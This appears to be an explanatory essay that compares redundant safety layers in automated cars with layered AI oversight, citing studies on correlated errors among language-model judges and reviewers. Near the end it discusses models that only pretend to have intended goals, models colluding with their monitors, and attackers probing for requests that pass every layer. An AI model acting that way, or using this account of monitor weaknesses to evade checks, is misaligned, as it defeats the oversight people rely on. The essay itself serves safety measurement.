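Suppose that a car's first layer fails 1,000 times and its backup catches 900 of them, leaving 100 joint failures. If 90% of the joint failures become public but only 1% of the catches do, the public record will contain 90 joint failures and nine catches. A reader would estimate from this record that the backup fails 91% of the time, when it actually fails 10% of the time.

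Even the failures that get past the safeguards are incompletely reported. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened earlier, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week.

Published counts of failures caught in a commercial fleet are hard to find. The closest substitute is Cao and colleagues' comparison of a camera detector and a lidar detector. Their results imply that the lidar detector found 42% of the objects the camera detector missed. A partly correlated backup can therefore catch much of what the first detector misses, though the 42% doesn't measure the share of dangerous failures that a complete second channel would catch in traffic.

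The incident record is still good evidence of how layers can fail together. It just can't supply the rate.

### How similar language models' mistakes are

Researchers can measure joint errors more easily in language models, because they can give hundreds of models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In the other, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

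This measure leaves out how often two models are wrong together, which matters for review because reviewers are likely to approve mistakes they would have made themselves. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design were more likely to make the same errors. So were more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap.

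Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether models judge similar models too kindly. Their similarity measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity measure also considers which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

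Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers. They caution that they found only correlations and that their similarity measure relies on multiple-choice questions.

Newer models follow the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted labels. The table gives results on the same 400 pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and frontier models, which are among the most capable commercial ones. The fourth column converts the error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

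| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five open-weight models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

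The three models in the second row come from different companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If their errors had been independent, their vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

Adding weaker models made the panel far more independent, but the three frontier models still had the most accurate vote. As in the image experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, low correlation helps little if it comes from extra mistakes. Correlation alone can also mislead. When Hossain and colleagues altered the labels so that one group of judges was wrong together more often, the correlation among all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but the majority's decisions became less reliable.

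In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli chose to include questions that divided them, so some of the "errors" are probably reasonable readings.

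Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also made nearly all the confident errors that another kind of automated judge made. Shared training habits could explain this, but so could unclear marking rules or disagreement among the human raters.

### What carries over from driving

Shared training and suppliers can undermine redundancy in both automated driving and AI safety. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions in which they might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the usual way of training language models. One trains a model on people's ratings of answers, another uses an AI system's ratings, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three might fail in the same five conditions, including one in which a model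 only pretends to have the intended goals. The analysis rests on judgement. It can identify common causes, as the list for the example car does, but it can't show how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated.

A safeguard is also weaker when the reviewer sees only what the system provides. Waymo's remote assistants, for example, look through the car's own cameras. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer given only the code has a similar problem, because it can't compare the code with what the customer wanted.

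Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested how much the reviewer's information matters. In their simulation, an AI agent proposed changes to computer systems, sometimes based on outdated data, and two small language models both had to approve them. When both models read data from the same source as the agent, they approved 62.9% of the unsafe changes. When one of them read an independently updated copy, they approved 22.9%. Changing the source reduced wrong approvals by 41 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for changing the model.

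Part of that gain came from the second model rejecting more changes in general. By itself, it rejected 63% of the safe changes when it read the independent copy, compared with 31% when it read the shared source. A separate test on financial documents also showed no benefit from an independent source. Still, the gain is consistent with the advice in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that layers should have partly independent observations, models and authority.

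Human review can become overloaded, as remote assistance did in San Francisco. Suppose software had accepted an answer in Kohli's test only when all nine models agreed, and had sent the rest to people. For every 1,000 questions, only 29 wrong answers would have got through, compared with 282 from the best single model, but people would have had to check 681. A shared trigger can suddenly increase this workload. If reviewers can clear 600 cases an hour and a faulty update raises arrivals from 400 to 1,200 an hour, 4,800 cases will be waiting after eight hours. Unlike a waiting robotaxi, other users of an AI system keep sending new requests during the backlog.

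### Where the comparison breaks down

Cars have the advantage of physically different sensors, while language models that review one another usually read the same text. The nearest equivalent to a different sensor is probably an independently maintained data source. A simple rule inside the target system can also help, like the geometric gate in the example car. In a live test by Zheng and colleagues, a rule that checked every condition at the moment of the change allowed no unsafe changes in 216 runs. But engineers can write such a rule only when they can state exactly what makes a change safe, which is hard for medical advice.

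A car can usually stop somewhere, although stopping can be dangerous, as it was in Wuhan. A chatbot can refuse to answer, which is even easier. An AI agent halfway through reorganising a company's records may have no similar fallback, since stopping there could leave the records unusable.

Developers of automated vehicles also get better feedback. A fleet drives millions of miles a week, and a crash is hard to overlook. Bad advice from an AI system, or a subtle error in a program it writes, may go unnoticed for months, and the developer may never learn which layer should have caught it.

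The most important difference from driving is that some people deliberately look for gaps in an AI system's safeguards, whereas hazards such as fog occur by chance. The probability that two layers both fail, E[θ_A θ_B], is an average over the situations that normally occur. Someone who wants to cause harm chooses the situation, so the average is a poor guide to that person's chance of success. If one request in a million would get past every layer, ordinary users will rarely send it, but a determined person may look for it and tell others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that developers have made their systems more robust but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

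Some shared causes of failure in driving are deliberate attacks, such as false satellite signals, but most are not attempts to defeat the safeguards. With general AI, the system itself might also work against its safeguards. Dung and Mai consider models that collude with the models meant to monitor them, which they describe as a hypothesis.

A developer that records blocked requests can detect someone searching for a gap in the safeguards and restrict their account after repeated attempts. A layer that stops most attempts therefore also gives the developer time to respond to the rest.

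### How much credit a second layer deserves

Correlated layers can still be worth having. Suppose two judges each err in 8% of cases, and their errors have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured between frontier models. In 1,000 decisions, one judge makes 80 errors. Both are wrong in about 48 cases, so comparing them would expose about 32 of the first judge's errors, though somebody would have to resolve about 64 disagreements. A developer would be wrong to remove the second judge, but also wrong to report only six joint errors, the approximate number predicted by multiplying the error rates.

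*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a similar benefit in a small experiment with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%. However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one.

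Even the best judges in these studies erred in several per cent of cases, so the studies can't show how often layers fail together when each fails very rarely. For safeguards against severe harm, developers need results from their own systems for all layers on the same requests. Ordinary logs don't provide these, because a request that the first filter blocks never reaches the later layers. The developer should run every layer on every test request, as with the example car's two channels, and count how often each fails when the others do.
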